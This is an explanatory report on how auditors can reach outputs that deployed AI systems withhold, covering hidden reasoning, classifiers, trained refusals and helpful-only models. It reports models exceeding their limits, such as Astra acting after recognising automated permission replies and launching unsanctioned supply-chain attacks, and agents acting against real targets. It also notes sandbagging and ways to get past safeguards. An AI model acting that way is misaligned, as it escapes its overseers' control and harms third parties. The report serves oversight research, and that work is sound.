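# Giving auditors access to outputs that deployed AI systems withhold

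## What do deployed AI systems withhold, and who needs to see it?

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer the public large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and answer requests by generating one word after another. The companies' products refuse some requests, cut off some answers, and either replace the model's working notes with a summary or hide them entirely. *Withheld output* is anything the model produces or could produce that the product does not show its user.

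Most users don't need to see the outputs that a deployed AI system withholds, but auditors often do. An *auditor* is an outside person or body that tests a developer's model or checks the developer's safety claims. If an auditor asks a public chatbot for help with a biological weapon and it refuses, the auditor learns that it refuses that wording, but not whether the model could have helped.

### The model and the system around it

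*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes between a model and a system. A model is a trained neural network, consisting of its architecture and its weights, the numbers set by training. A system is an application that a company builds around a model, with a user interface, data pipelines and safety filters. One model can be used in many systems that carry quite different risks, and the EU's AI Act regulates models and systems through distinct mechanisms. The *production system* is the one the public uses, and it includes the model, its filters, its interface and the standing instructions that the developer gives it.

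Much withholding is done by the system around a model, without changing the model itself. For example, anyone can download and run OpenAI's gpt-oss models and read their *raw chain of thought*, the full reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises builders not to show that text to end users, since it may contain harmful content or reveal the builder's own instructions to the model. For the models it hosts, OpenAI itself decides to withhold the reasoning. According to its *Reasoning models*, customers pay for the reasoning but cannot see it through the company's programming interface (API).

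By contrast, developers train refusals into the model's weights, so refusals stay with the model wherever it is used. The term *safeguards* covers both kinds of protection, as well as monitoring. In September 2026, OpenAI described how it prepared its GPT-6 Astra model and listed its layers of safeguards as trained refusals, system-level safety classifiers, and detection and disruption of abuse after the fact.

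### One request on its way through

Suppose a security engineer at a water utility has installed the manufacturer's fix for a flaw in a pump controller. To confirm that the fix works, the engineer asks an AI system for a working exploit, a program that attacks the flaw. The purpose is defensive, but an attacker could use the same program. Anthropic documents its Claude models in enough detail to trace such a request from start to finish, though other developers' systems will differ in the specifics.

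The interface first runs validation checks on the input, including one for copyright. If the input fails, the interface returns an error code, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains.

*Classifiers* are separate models that screen prompts or answers and can block them. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. A technical manual that the engineer attached could therefore trigger a block that the question alone would not. Anthropic lists exploit generation among the things that its cybersecurity classifiers may flag. If they flag the request before the model has written anything, the engineer's software receives an empty reply marked as a refusal, with the category "cyber", as described in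 Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. In the chat application, an older and less capable model then takes over the request by default, and a notice tells the user about the switch. The engineer may get a usable answer from the older model, but the stronger model's answer is still withheld.

If the classifiers let the request through, the model usually starts by reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. The customer can get a summary written by a different model, but newer models return an empty field by default. In both cases, the response includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software sends back on the next turn for Anthropic's servers to decrypt. The engineer can't read the hidden text, which might contain the whole exploit or a passage weighing whether the engineer's story is plausible.

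After reasoning, the model answers or declines. In a *trained refusal*, the model declines in its reply because it has learned to turn down certain requests, without any filter being involved. Anthropic treats this as distinct from a classifier block, but its documents differ on how the two look from outside. *Handle streaming refusals* lists the model's own refusals as standard text responses, whereas according to a June 2026 Anthropic billing guide, both carry the same refusal marker. This small inconsistency matters to anyone who counts refusals by counting markers, because a polite reply that answers only half the question may not be counted.

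If the model begins to write the exploit, classifiers can still stop it partway through. Classifiers have screened answers as well as prompts since at least the filters described in Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*. Anthropic tells customers to discard any fragment that arrived before the block. If a customer has turned on the automatic retry and requested the answer in one piece, the response omits the fragment, but the usage record still lists its length in tokens (words or parts of words). Since its GPT-5.6 model, OpenAI has added *activation classifiers*, which work on the model's internal signals.

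Finally, a chat window shows the words a model chose but not the numbers behind the choice. At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks one token. A token's *log-probability* is the natural logarithm of its probability, so 0 means certainty and about −4.6 means one chance in a hundred. Suppose the engineer's reply opens with a refusal. If the model gave that opening a probability of 0.99, repeating the request would nearly always produce the same opening. If it gave 0.6, and the system picks words in proportion to their probabilities, about four repeats in ten would open differently. The engineer would see the same refusal in both cases. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, give this as a reason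 to show testers log-probabilities, which let them estimate the spread of a model's behaviour directly, without repeating the same request many times.

### Why developers hold it back

Developers most often say that they withhold outputs to prevent harm to others, and for the newest models this is a weighty reason. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the model's protections in response. Anthropic's filters on Sonnet 4.5 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

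Such filters also block legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges this for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and organisations in those fields can apply for fewer restrictions through its verification programmes. Its pricing may indicate where the errors are more common. Anthropic charges for refusals made before any output in biology, the development of competing AI models and the extraction of reasoning, because it says it measures few false positives in those categories. Cybersecurity is not among them, so the water engineer is probably in a category where the filter errs more.

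The documentation cites illegality as a reason for withholding outputs less than one might expect. The copyright check is the clear case of withholding on legal grounds. Acting on much of what the harm filters block would be a crime, but Anthropic and OpenAI justify those filters by the potential harm rather than by the law. The block on help with competing AI models is contractual, based on Anthropic's commercial terms.

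Companies keep reasoning secret mainly to stop competitors from copying their models. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities, and reasoning text is especially useful for it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that the company encrypts Claude's reasoning to prevent this. It also says that distillers work on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts, and that the copies can have the original's capabilities without its safeguards. The missing safeguards add a safety reason for secrecy to the commercial one. Both reasons may be real, and an outsider has no good way of telling how much each influences the decision. Log-probabilities are also commercially sensitive because, as Charnock and colleagues note, an analyst can use them to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture.

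When OpenAI first hid a model's reasoning, it was fairly open about having several reasons. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) named user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring, and OpenAI admitted that the decision had disadvantages. Its later developer guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, gives the reason simply as safety. The monitoring argument is that the chain of thought helps catch bad behaviour only if it reflects what the model is really doing, and training it to look acceptable spoils that. The reasoning therefore has to stay untrained, so it may contain text that the company does not want to show customers. This is a reasonably good argument for hiding reasoning from the general public, but it doesn't justify hiding it from auditors, who would be doing the monitoring that the argument is meant to protect.

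Developers also withhold information to protect the safeguards themselves. Someone who could see a filter's every response could learn where it fails, and Charnock and colleagues count knowledge of classifier weaknesses among the most damaging things a tester could leak. Anthropic also protects its safeguards by billing for certain refusals, which it says it does to disrupt attempts to get around them at scale.

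### Hidden text and text that never existed

For an auditor, the reason for withholding text matters less than whether the text exists. The raw chain of thought exists, and so does the fragment that a classifier cut off, at least for a moment. If someone kept a record of either, the developer can disclose it without changing the model. But some customers and testers work under *zero data retention*, an arrangement in which the developer does not store their prompts and answers. Log-probabilities are easier to recover, because anyone who has the model and the complete text, including the hidden reasoning, can compute them again.

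If a model declines to write an answer, there is no record of that answer. If a classifier blocked the request before it reached the model, the developer can switch the classifier off and run the request again on the same model. Switching off a classifier doesn't remove a trained refusal, and getting past one by design requires a different model, usually a *helpful-only model*. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines this as a model specially post-trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. Its answers are good evidence of what the underlying network can do, but weaker evidence of what the deployed model would have said, because the deployed model was trained differently.

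*Sandbagging*, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test, is an awkward in-between case. A sandbagged answer looks complete, with no marker, block or refusal, and the better answer may never have existed as text. The model's reasoning may reveal the sandbagging, which OpenAI cites as a reason for letting some outside testers read the chain of thought directly.

*Pre-mitigation testing* examines a model without its safeguards to find out what it could do for someone who got past them. *Post-mitigation testing* examines it with the safeguards on to find out what a user can actually obtain. OpenAI says that outside organisations in cybersecurity and biosafety did both kinds of testing on GPT-5. The types of assessment that Hurel and colleagues describe roughly follow this division. A dangerous-capability assessment looks at the model before safety measures apply. A safeguard test needs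 those measures in place because it attacks them. Studies of human uplift, which measure how far a model helps people to carry out harmful tasks, can be done with or without safeguards. A propensity assessment looks for tendencies such as deception or sabotage. A helpful-only model is a doubtful substitute for the deployed model in this case, so testers would rather have the deployed model itself, with its reasoning exposed.

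### Who asks to see it

People who ask for withheld output want to find out different things. Among the specialist auditors, the non-profit METR measures how far a model can carry out substantial tasks on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. The security company Irregular wants to know what a model can do in a cyberattack. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on auditing for safety and security more broadly.

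Government institutes test AI systems to find out whether a model threatens public safety or national security. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Since 2025, its mandate has centred on national security.

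Subject experts know the work that a model might assist, so they can judge whether its help would make a practical difference. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of these experts a helpful-only model and had them try biological scenarios they devised themselves. The experts scored how much the answers would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice, which they could not have done if the model had refused to answer.

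Independent researchers want to check published claims and repeat other people's results, but they often have only the commercial product. Charnock and colleagues point out that its guardrails can hide how capable the model is, and its request limits can keep a test too small to be statistically meaningful.

*Demonstrators* show a model's suppressed behaviour to non-specialists, such as officials, legislators or journalists, to establish that a risk is real. One clear instance may be enough for this, whereas an auditor needs hundreds of runs and a failure rate. Access arrangements have developed around auditors' needs. OpenAI sorts its third-party assessments into independent evaluations, reviews of its methods and probing by subject experts, and Hurel and colleagues limit their framework to evaluation companies and independent researchers. A demonstrator who is neither has no obvious place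 in either scheme.

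## What does an auditor miss by testing only the public product?

An auditor who tests only the public product gets one score for the model and its safeguards together, and two very different models can get the same score.

Suppose a model would succeed on a share *c* of a set of hazardous tasks if it answered them all, but the system blocks a share *r* of them through trained refusals or classifiers. If we assume for simplicity that the system is as likely to block a task the model would get wrong as one it would get right, the auditor sees a success rate of (1 − *r*) × *c*.

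A capable, heavily guarded model with *c* = 60% and *r* = 90% scores 0.1 × 60%, or 6%. A weak model with no safeguards, for which *c* = 6% and *r* = 0, also scores 6%. If an attacker finds a technique that cuts *r* from 90% to 10%, the guarded model's score rises to 54%, while the weak model's stays at 6% because it has no safeguards to bypass.

Persistence alone can have a similar effect. If each rewording of a blocked request has an independent 10% chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts will get through about 65% of the time. An auditor who asks once per task will miss this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accounts for repeated attempts in tests against automated attackers, where the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt.

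### Working backwards from a public score

An auditor who can count the blocks can tell the two models apart. If the product blocked 90 of 100 tasks and the model solved 6 of the 10 it answered, the auditor can divide 6 by 10 and recover the 60% success rate. The weak model, which answered all 100 and solved 6, would score 6%.

This estimate is uncertain, though, because six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%. It also depends on the independence assumption, which is probably false because developers build classifiers to pick out the most dangerous requests. The ten tasks that got through may therefore be easier than the other ninety. Without the assumption, the blocked tasks could all have been failures or all successes, so the auditor knows only that *c* lies between 6% and 96%. Even that range could be too narrow if the system gave half-answers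 with no refusal marker.

OpenAI met this problem when it tested Astra on the practical laboratory knowledge needed to create a biological threat, using 60 multiple-choice questions it had written with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Astra scored 63.33%, or 38 questions, against a warning threshold of 80%. But it had declined many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counted every refusal as a success, which was 90%, or 54 questions. If the difference of 16 is the number of questions Astra declined, it answered 44 and got 38 right, which is about 86%. Astra would therefore probably have scored above the threshold if it had answered every question.

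Counting refusals as successes is cautious, but the adjusted score rises whenever a model refuses more, even if it is no more capable. OpenAI reports that Astra refused notably more than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training. For the biological tests tied to its highest risk level, "Critical", OpenAI used a helpful-only version instead.

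### The proposal to publish both results

OpenAI can choose between these methods because it has both versions of the model. Everyone else depends on what developers publish. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reviewed what six developers had disclosed about models released mostly in 2024 and argued that it was too little.

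Only OpenAI's report on its o1 model compared the versions with and without safeguards in detail. Google's dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the safeguarded model, although customers could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own data). Meta summed up its tests of Llama 3.1 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in one sentence and didn't make clear which version it had tested. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude models and reported whether they had crossed its thresholds, but gave no results with safeguards on. Alibaba's disclosure was cursory, and DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety evaluation. Outside testers had mostly worked with safeguarded models, perhaps because they had no access to other versions.

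Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely tested both versions, used inconsistent methods and terms, and often reported results too vague to guide policy. The inconsistent terms can distort results considerably. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as run "without guardrails", yet the models still refused some requests. In the earlier example, if classifiers block 80% of the tasks given to the guarded model and trained refusals stop half of the rest, together they account for the original 90%. A tester who switched off only the classifiers would then measure a success rate of 30%, when the model's real rate is 60%. A result "with safeguards off" is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester says which safeguards were off.

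The main argument for publishing both results is that release decisions depend on the combination:

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What Bowen and colleagues advise |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Refuses consistently | Probably safe to offer as an online service or to publish the weights |
| No dangerous capability found | Often complies | May still be safe to release, but stronger safeguards must come before a more capable model |
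| Dangerous capability | Refuses consistently | May be safe as a restricted online service; protect the weights from theft, give no access to internals, and offer fine-tuning only with highly reliable safeguards |
| Dangerous capability | Often complies | Strengthen the safeguards before any deployment |

This table leads to very different advice for the guarded model and the weak model, even though their public scores are identical. The weak model's developer could perhaps publish its weights. If the guarded model's developer did so, anyone could remove the safeguards and get the model's full 60% performance.

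Someone still has to decide how much capability is too much. Bowen and colleagues tested their scheme on four models from 2024, using accuracy on about 400 chemistry questions as a stand-in for dangerous capability. GPT-4o scored between 70% and 75% and complied with about half of a separate set of openly dangerous requests. OpenAI should have strengthened GPT-4o's safeguards before any deployment if 60% accuracy is unacceptable, but all four models were fit to deploy if anything up to 80% is acceptable. Bowen and colleagues offered these figures only as an illustration.

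Bowen and colleagues argue that tests should also inform planning, so refusal rates and capability results are both useful even when one of them is enough to argue that a model is safe. If a model can't do anything dangerous, its refusal rate hardly matters for its own safety, but it shows whether the same safeguards are likely to work on a more dangerous successor. If a model refuses reliably, perhaps its hidden abilities don't make it unsafe, but capability results show how bad a failure of the safeguards would be. The case for capability results seems stronger, because a developer can test a successor's safeguards once it exists but can't recall weights that it has published or that someone has stolen.

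Under the proposal, companies would give detailed results to government institutes in confidence where publishing them was risky, but would still tell the public at least whether a model had crossed a stated threshold. The proposal acknowledges that making a helpful-only model just for testing creates its own security risk, and calls for tight access controls to manage it.

### Does the auditor need to see inside the model?

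The wider claim that public access isn't enough goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). With *black-box access*, an auditor can only send a system requests and observe its outputs. The paper argues that auditors who can also examine the weights and internal signals can mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it. Documents, training data and the developer's own test results would help auditors examine how the company built the model and design better-targeted tests. The paper also argues that auditors should state what access they had, since readers can't interpret a result without knowing it.

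Some later evidence supports them. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before release, the model often asked for permission to take a questionable action, got an automated reply, and sometimes went ahead. OpenAI reports that in some of these cases, Astra's raw chain of thought showed that it had recognised the reply as automated. An auditor who saw only the actions could have taken this for an honest misunderstanding. The chain of thought is less reliable as evidence of sandbagging, because Astra could hide sandbagging when told to.

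Other evidence suggests that black-box testing can achieve more than the 2024 paper's title implies. Bowen and colleagues had no pre-mitigation models for their trial, so they chose multiple-choice questions harmless enough that the public products almost never refused them. This gave them a minimum estimate of each model's hidden knowledge without needing anyone's permission. The method may be becoming less effective, since Astra refused many multiple-choice questions in the laboratory-knowledge test.

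The most striking capability results of 2026 did not require access to a model's internals either. AISI gave models a task with the safeguards off and checked whether they completed it, which is otherwise black-box testing. Removing the safeguards seems to matter more than access to reasoning and internals for finding out how much harm a model could do. That access matters more for finding out why a model acted as it did.

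### Results with the safeguards off

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route for an attack. The models had to gain administrative control of the systems in the network's research section without human help (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

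In the formula, *c* was about 100% for both Astra models and zero for Sol. When *c* is 100%, the score is 1 − *r*, so a test of the public product measures only the safeguards. If those safeguards blocked every attempt, a public test would score the Astra models at zero, the same as Sol, even though only the Astra models could take over the network.

AISI listed substantial limits. The network had automated protection but no human or AI defenders responding to the attack, and AISI had turned off some built-in Windows security features for technical reasons. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. All of this made the task easier than breaking into a well-defended company. Other choices may have made the score too low. Help Net Security reports that AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the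 model could improve the results.

AISI's September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra, run with the model's cyber classifiers switched off, examined unauthorised action by the model itself. OpenAI treats this as one of two routes to severe cyber harm; the other is people misusing the model. Zero Energy bears mainly on misuse, because AISI instructed the models to attack. In the September test, AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated everything Astra touched, so no real system was at risk.

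The question was whether Astra would attack targets outside the exercise. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), it completed a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other programs depend on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. These percentages measure how often a model chose to carry out such an attack and succeeded. They are not values of *c*, because nobody had asked for the attacks.

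Neither Help Net Security's report nor the system card's account of AISI's work includes a comparison with the safeguards on. AISI notes only that OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. Readers therefore can't calculate from these sources how often the deployed product would complete such an attack.

The 29.2% is also uncertain as an absolute rate. OpenAI's system card, published before AISI's post, reports the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The two accounts may be counting different things or using different versions of the test. Astra also often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, which may have changed how it behaved. But simulation can't explain all such behaviour. When agents in another of AISI's cyber evaluations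 reached the live internet, they took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Most of those actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and none from Astra.

### The case for testing the product that people use

The public doesn't use models with the classifiers switched off, so one can fairly argue that post-mitigation results describe the real risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes a version of this point from the deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on Zero Energy, who warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. According to TRT Haber's Turkish-language report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release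 version and that the released model has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber assistance.

Testing the product can also reveal faults that a capability test would miss. AISI used the ordinary customer interface and found that up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. OpenAI's system card includes AISI's warning that this could undermine any monitoring that relies on the summaries.

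But the real risk changes as *r* changes. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said in December 2025 that every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way. It also reported progress, as the time AISI's experts needed to find a general bypass had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. Two months later, AISI announced an automated technique that produces such bypasses even against the best-defended systems. *r* also differs between users. OpenAI and Anthropic relax some restrictions for vetted customers, and someone who stole the weights would face no classifiers.

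The objection therefore holds only for some questions. Post-mitigation testing shows what users can get today, how hard a determined attacker would have to work to get more, and how often the filters block legitimate requests, such as those from the engineer at the water utility. Pre-mitigation testing shows how reliable the safeguards need to be. To measure how well the safeguards work, an auditor needs both results on the same tasks. If the success rate is 60% without safeguards and 6% with them, the safeguards prevent nine-tenths of the successes. Testing what a model does unprompted requires the deployed model itself, but perhaps with the classifiers off so that they don't interrupt the behaviour.

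Developers' own teams generally see far more than any outsider, which leads to another objection, that outside testing of unprotected models adds little. OpenAI reran 54,218 internal coding tasks to compare Astra's conduct with Sol's. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, could see its reasoning for two of them, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence either way. AISI ran out of time for some of its planned tests.

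That conclusion doesn't follow, because a team finds only what its tests can elicit. In one OpenAI test, which planted an off-limits target beside very difficult cyber tasks, Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. In AISI's supply-chain test the order reversed, and Astra completed unsanctioned attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both teams tested without cyber safeguards. OpenAI had cautioned that its result didn't show that Astra would respect every boundary, and AISI, with less time and less access, found a boundary that Astra crossed. An auditor limited to the public product might well have missed this, because the classifiers could have stopped those runs before any attack was complete.

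## How do developers give auditors the answers that refusals and filters block?

A developer can lift a classifier's block by changing a setting, but removing a trained refusal requires changing the model. The developer can switch classifiers off for an auditor, exempt the auditor's account, or admit the auditor to a programme that gives approved users a less restricted model. For refusals, it can supply a helpful-only model or let the auditor retrain the released one. It can also run the auditor's tests in-house on an unprotected model and return the results, without giving the auditor access to that model.

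### Switching off the classifiers

A developer can give auditors the withheld answers through an *audit endpoint*, a separate connection to the model with its own credentials and settings. Requests go to the same model that the public uses, but the classifiers either don't run or run without blocking anything.

Trained refusals remain even when every classifier is disabled, so the model could still refuse the water-utility engineer's request for an exploit. In refusal training, the developer adjusts the model's weights until declining is the most probable reply to certain requests. The same weights produce the model's answers to everything else, so there is no separate program to switch off.

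Some filters may also stay on. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades nine AI developers in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). In it, Google DeepMind says that when outsiders tested its Gemini 3.1 Pro model, it removed the filters relevant to each tester's field. This suggests that a cybersecurity tester could still have been blocked by the biology filters.

An auditor can work out what each layer of protection contributes by testing with the classifiers on and then off. Suppose the public product blocks 90 of 100 hazardous tasks, and the model declines 50 of them once the classifiers are off. The classifiers were therefore stopping 40 tasks that the model would have attempted. Refusals like the other 50 can hide what a model is capable of, so OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that test reports state how many results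 refusals affected.

Being able to turn a classifier off is also the shallowest kind of access to it. In two deeper kinds that Charnock and colleagues describe, the auditor sees the classifier's response to each prompt and answer, or tests the classifier separately from the model. These help an auditor find weaknesses in the safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave both government institutes several early versions of its classifiers, including for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. For GPT-5.5, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI gave AISI prototype safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content and its monitoring models' chains of thought.

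Switching off classifiers takes little work, since the developer doesn't have to build another model. The bigger drawback is the risk that an unprotected model does damage during the test. In tests where AISI had disabled the developers' cyber safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access, agents took unsanctioned action against real targets. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. Investigators found no real-world harm, and AISI said its set-up did not reflect commercial use.

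### Exempting vetted accounts

An exemption stops certain classifiers from blocking requests from a customer's account. The customer still uses the ordinary production system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists access controls for such exemptions among the company's protections against chemical and biological misuse.

The exemption leaves trained refusals in place, along with the filters for any subject it doesn't cover. An auditor who tests through an exempted account therefore learns what a vetted customer can obtain. This is useful because vetted customers are real users, and a test of the public product doesn't show what access they have. But both tests are poor measures of the model's capability, because refusals and filters can still block answers it could give.

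This method probably takes the developer the least work, because the vetting process and account settings already exist. But developers built that process to decide whether a customer has a legitimate use for the model, such as medical research or network defence. An auditor wants to check whether the developer's claims are true, and a form designed for customers may not include that as an option.

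### Trusted-access programmes

Some developers go further and offer approved users a separate, more permissive product. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, for example, describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two configurations of one model with the same weights. Fable 5 is for general release and has additional safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 is available only through Project Glasswing, to vetted partners that defend critical software infrastructure.

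Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights, so an auditor with access to both could attribute any difference in their scores to the safeguards rather than to training. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 on tasks that don't trigger its classifiers, and about as well as the older Opus 4.8 on tasks that do, as one would expect if Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. An auditor who tested only Fable 5 on dangerous tasks might therefore be measuring Opus 4.8 much of the time. Mythos 5 may still decline some of an auditor's requests, because it has the same trained refusals as Fable 5.

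Auditors have difficulty getting into trusted-access programmes, which exist for the cybersecurity researchers and companies that use models for defence, because being an auditor doesn't make someone eligible. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* separates access for these defenders from access for governments and access for independent evaluators.

Private companies can get access to a less restricted model before an experienced government auditor does, as happened with Anthropic's next model. Mythos 5.1 launched on 1 September 2026 with relaxed safeguards, for approved Glasswing partners only. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the *Financial Times*, Anthropic did not let AISI, one of the most experienced public auditors, test the model before release, although it gave access to similar American organisations.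 This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. eWeek reports that Anthropic is working to expand access.

### Supplying a helpful-only model

None of these methods shows what a model could do on the tasks it declines. An auditor needs a version that doesn't decline them, and developers disclose little about how they make one. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to post-training but doesn't describe the methods. Post-training is the stage in which a developer shapes how a model responds, after the model has learned from large amounts of text. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes its helpful-only versions as models with safeguards and other harmlessness training "removed". That could mean Anthropic left the training out or trained the model further to undo it.

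Either route can leave the helpful-only model weaker than the released one. If a developer copies the model before harmlessness training and stops there, the copy may also miss later training that made the released model better at reasoning or using tools. If the developer trains refusals away afterwards, the extra training may damage other skills.

A helpful-only version could also be more capable than the released model. Refusal training may leave the released model inclined to give vague answers on sensitive subjects, even when it doesn't refuse. Developers also sometimes try to suppress dangerous skills. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training. A helpful-only version that skipped that step might be better at cyberattacks than the released model.

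An auditor who tests a helpful-only version can draw a fairly strong conclusion about what the underlying network can do, provided that version resembles the released model closely enough. When Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could run an online influence operation by itself, the released model refused the tasks, which left open whether it could have done them. The helpful-only version, Anthropic reports, remained well below the capability needed, so the refusals were not the only thing preventing harm. This is reassuring unless the helpful-only version was weaker than the released model at the relevant skills.

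An auditor also has to check that a helpful-only model is really trying. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's description of one such check. The company randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of several versions of Opus 4.6, including a helpful-only one, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade each for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. This check costs little to run, but one Claude model may miss what another conceals.

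The main drawback is the security risk, because anyone who obtains a helpful-only model has the developer's most capable system without its refusals. By default, OpenAI gives outside testers models intended for the public. It supplies helpful-only versions under strict security measures when a test requires them. Auditors also have to do some of the security work. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published while it was preparing GPT-6 Astra, that it would send outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk work. A small research group may struggle to meet such recommendations.

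### Experts who tried their own scenarios

OpenAI assembled a panel of biology experts for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and their work shows what people can learn from a helpful-only model that they couldn't learn from a fixed set of questions. The experts worked through scenarios from beginning to end and gave their judgements in structured surveys. They scored how useful the model was and noted where it materially helped with a particular step and where it only produced a less useful summary.

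OpenAI wanted to test its own claims about *novice uplift*, which is how much closer a model brings a motivated beginner to carrying out a harmful task competently. It distinguishes this testing from red teaming, which attacks particular safeguards. OpenAI used the results in the overall assessment for both launches and included them in the system cards.

The panel's scores are informed opinions about uplift rather than measurements of it, because experts were judging on behalf of novices. An expert may overrate an answer by filling in missing steps without noticing, or underrate it because it tells them nothing new.

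A controlled trial comes closer to measuring it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic recruited the participants through two outside companies, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed rubric.

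This design lets outsiders use an unprotected model and judge the results while the developer keeps control of the set-up. But each group had only ten people, so the difference between two average scores has to be nearly as large as the usual spread of scores within a group (about 0.94 standard deviations) to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. A trial of this size could easily miss a moderate but important effect.

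Such trials have also become harder to find. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found none for the flagship model of any of the nine developers it graded, although Anthropic had run them for Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic relied partly on nine biology experts and two chemistry experts. The experts found the model good at combining published work but weak at tasks that needed a new approach.

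### Letting the auditor fine-tune

An auditor with fine-tuning access can supply example requests with the answers the model should give, and the developer's computers adjust a copy of the weights to make those answers more probable. The auditor therefore doesn't have to rely on the developer's method for making a helpful-only model.

Standard fine-tuning reduces the *loss*, which is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the tokens in the example answers. If the model gives the first token of a compliant answer a 1% chance, that token adds about 4.6 to the loss, compared with about 0.1 at a 90% chance. Each weight update shifts probability from refusing to complying, and the change often carries over to requests that weren't among the examples.

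The classifiers stay on unless the developer switches them off too. A developer can also reject harmful fine-tuning examples, which is presumably why Charnock and colleagues specify "unfiltered" fine-tuning. They consider fine-tuning especially valuable for testing models that users can modify, such as those with published weights. For these models, the auditor's result approximates what an attacker could achieve with the same examples and computing power.

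Fine-tuning can teach a model a skill as well as uncover one it already has. If an auditor trains a model on detailed answers about toxic chemistry and its chemistry score rises, the model may have learned some chemistry from those answers. The auditor can reduce this problem by using examples from an unrelated subject, so that the model learns to comply without learning the answers to the test.

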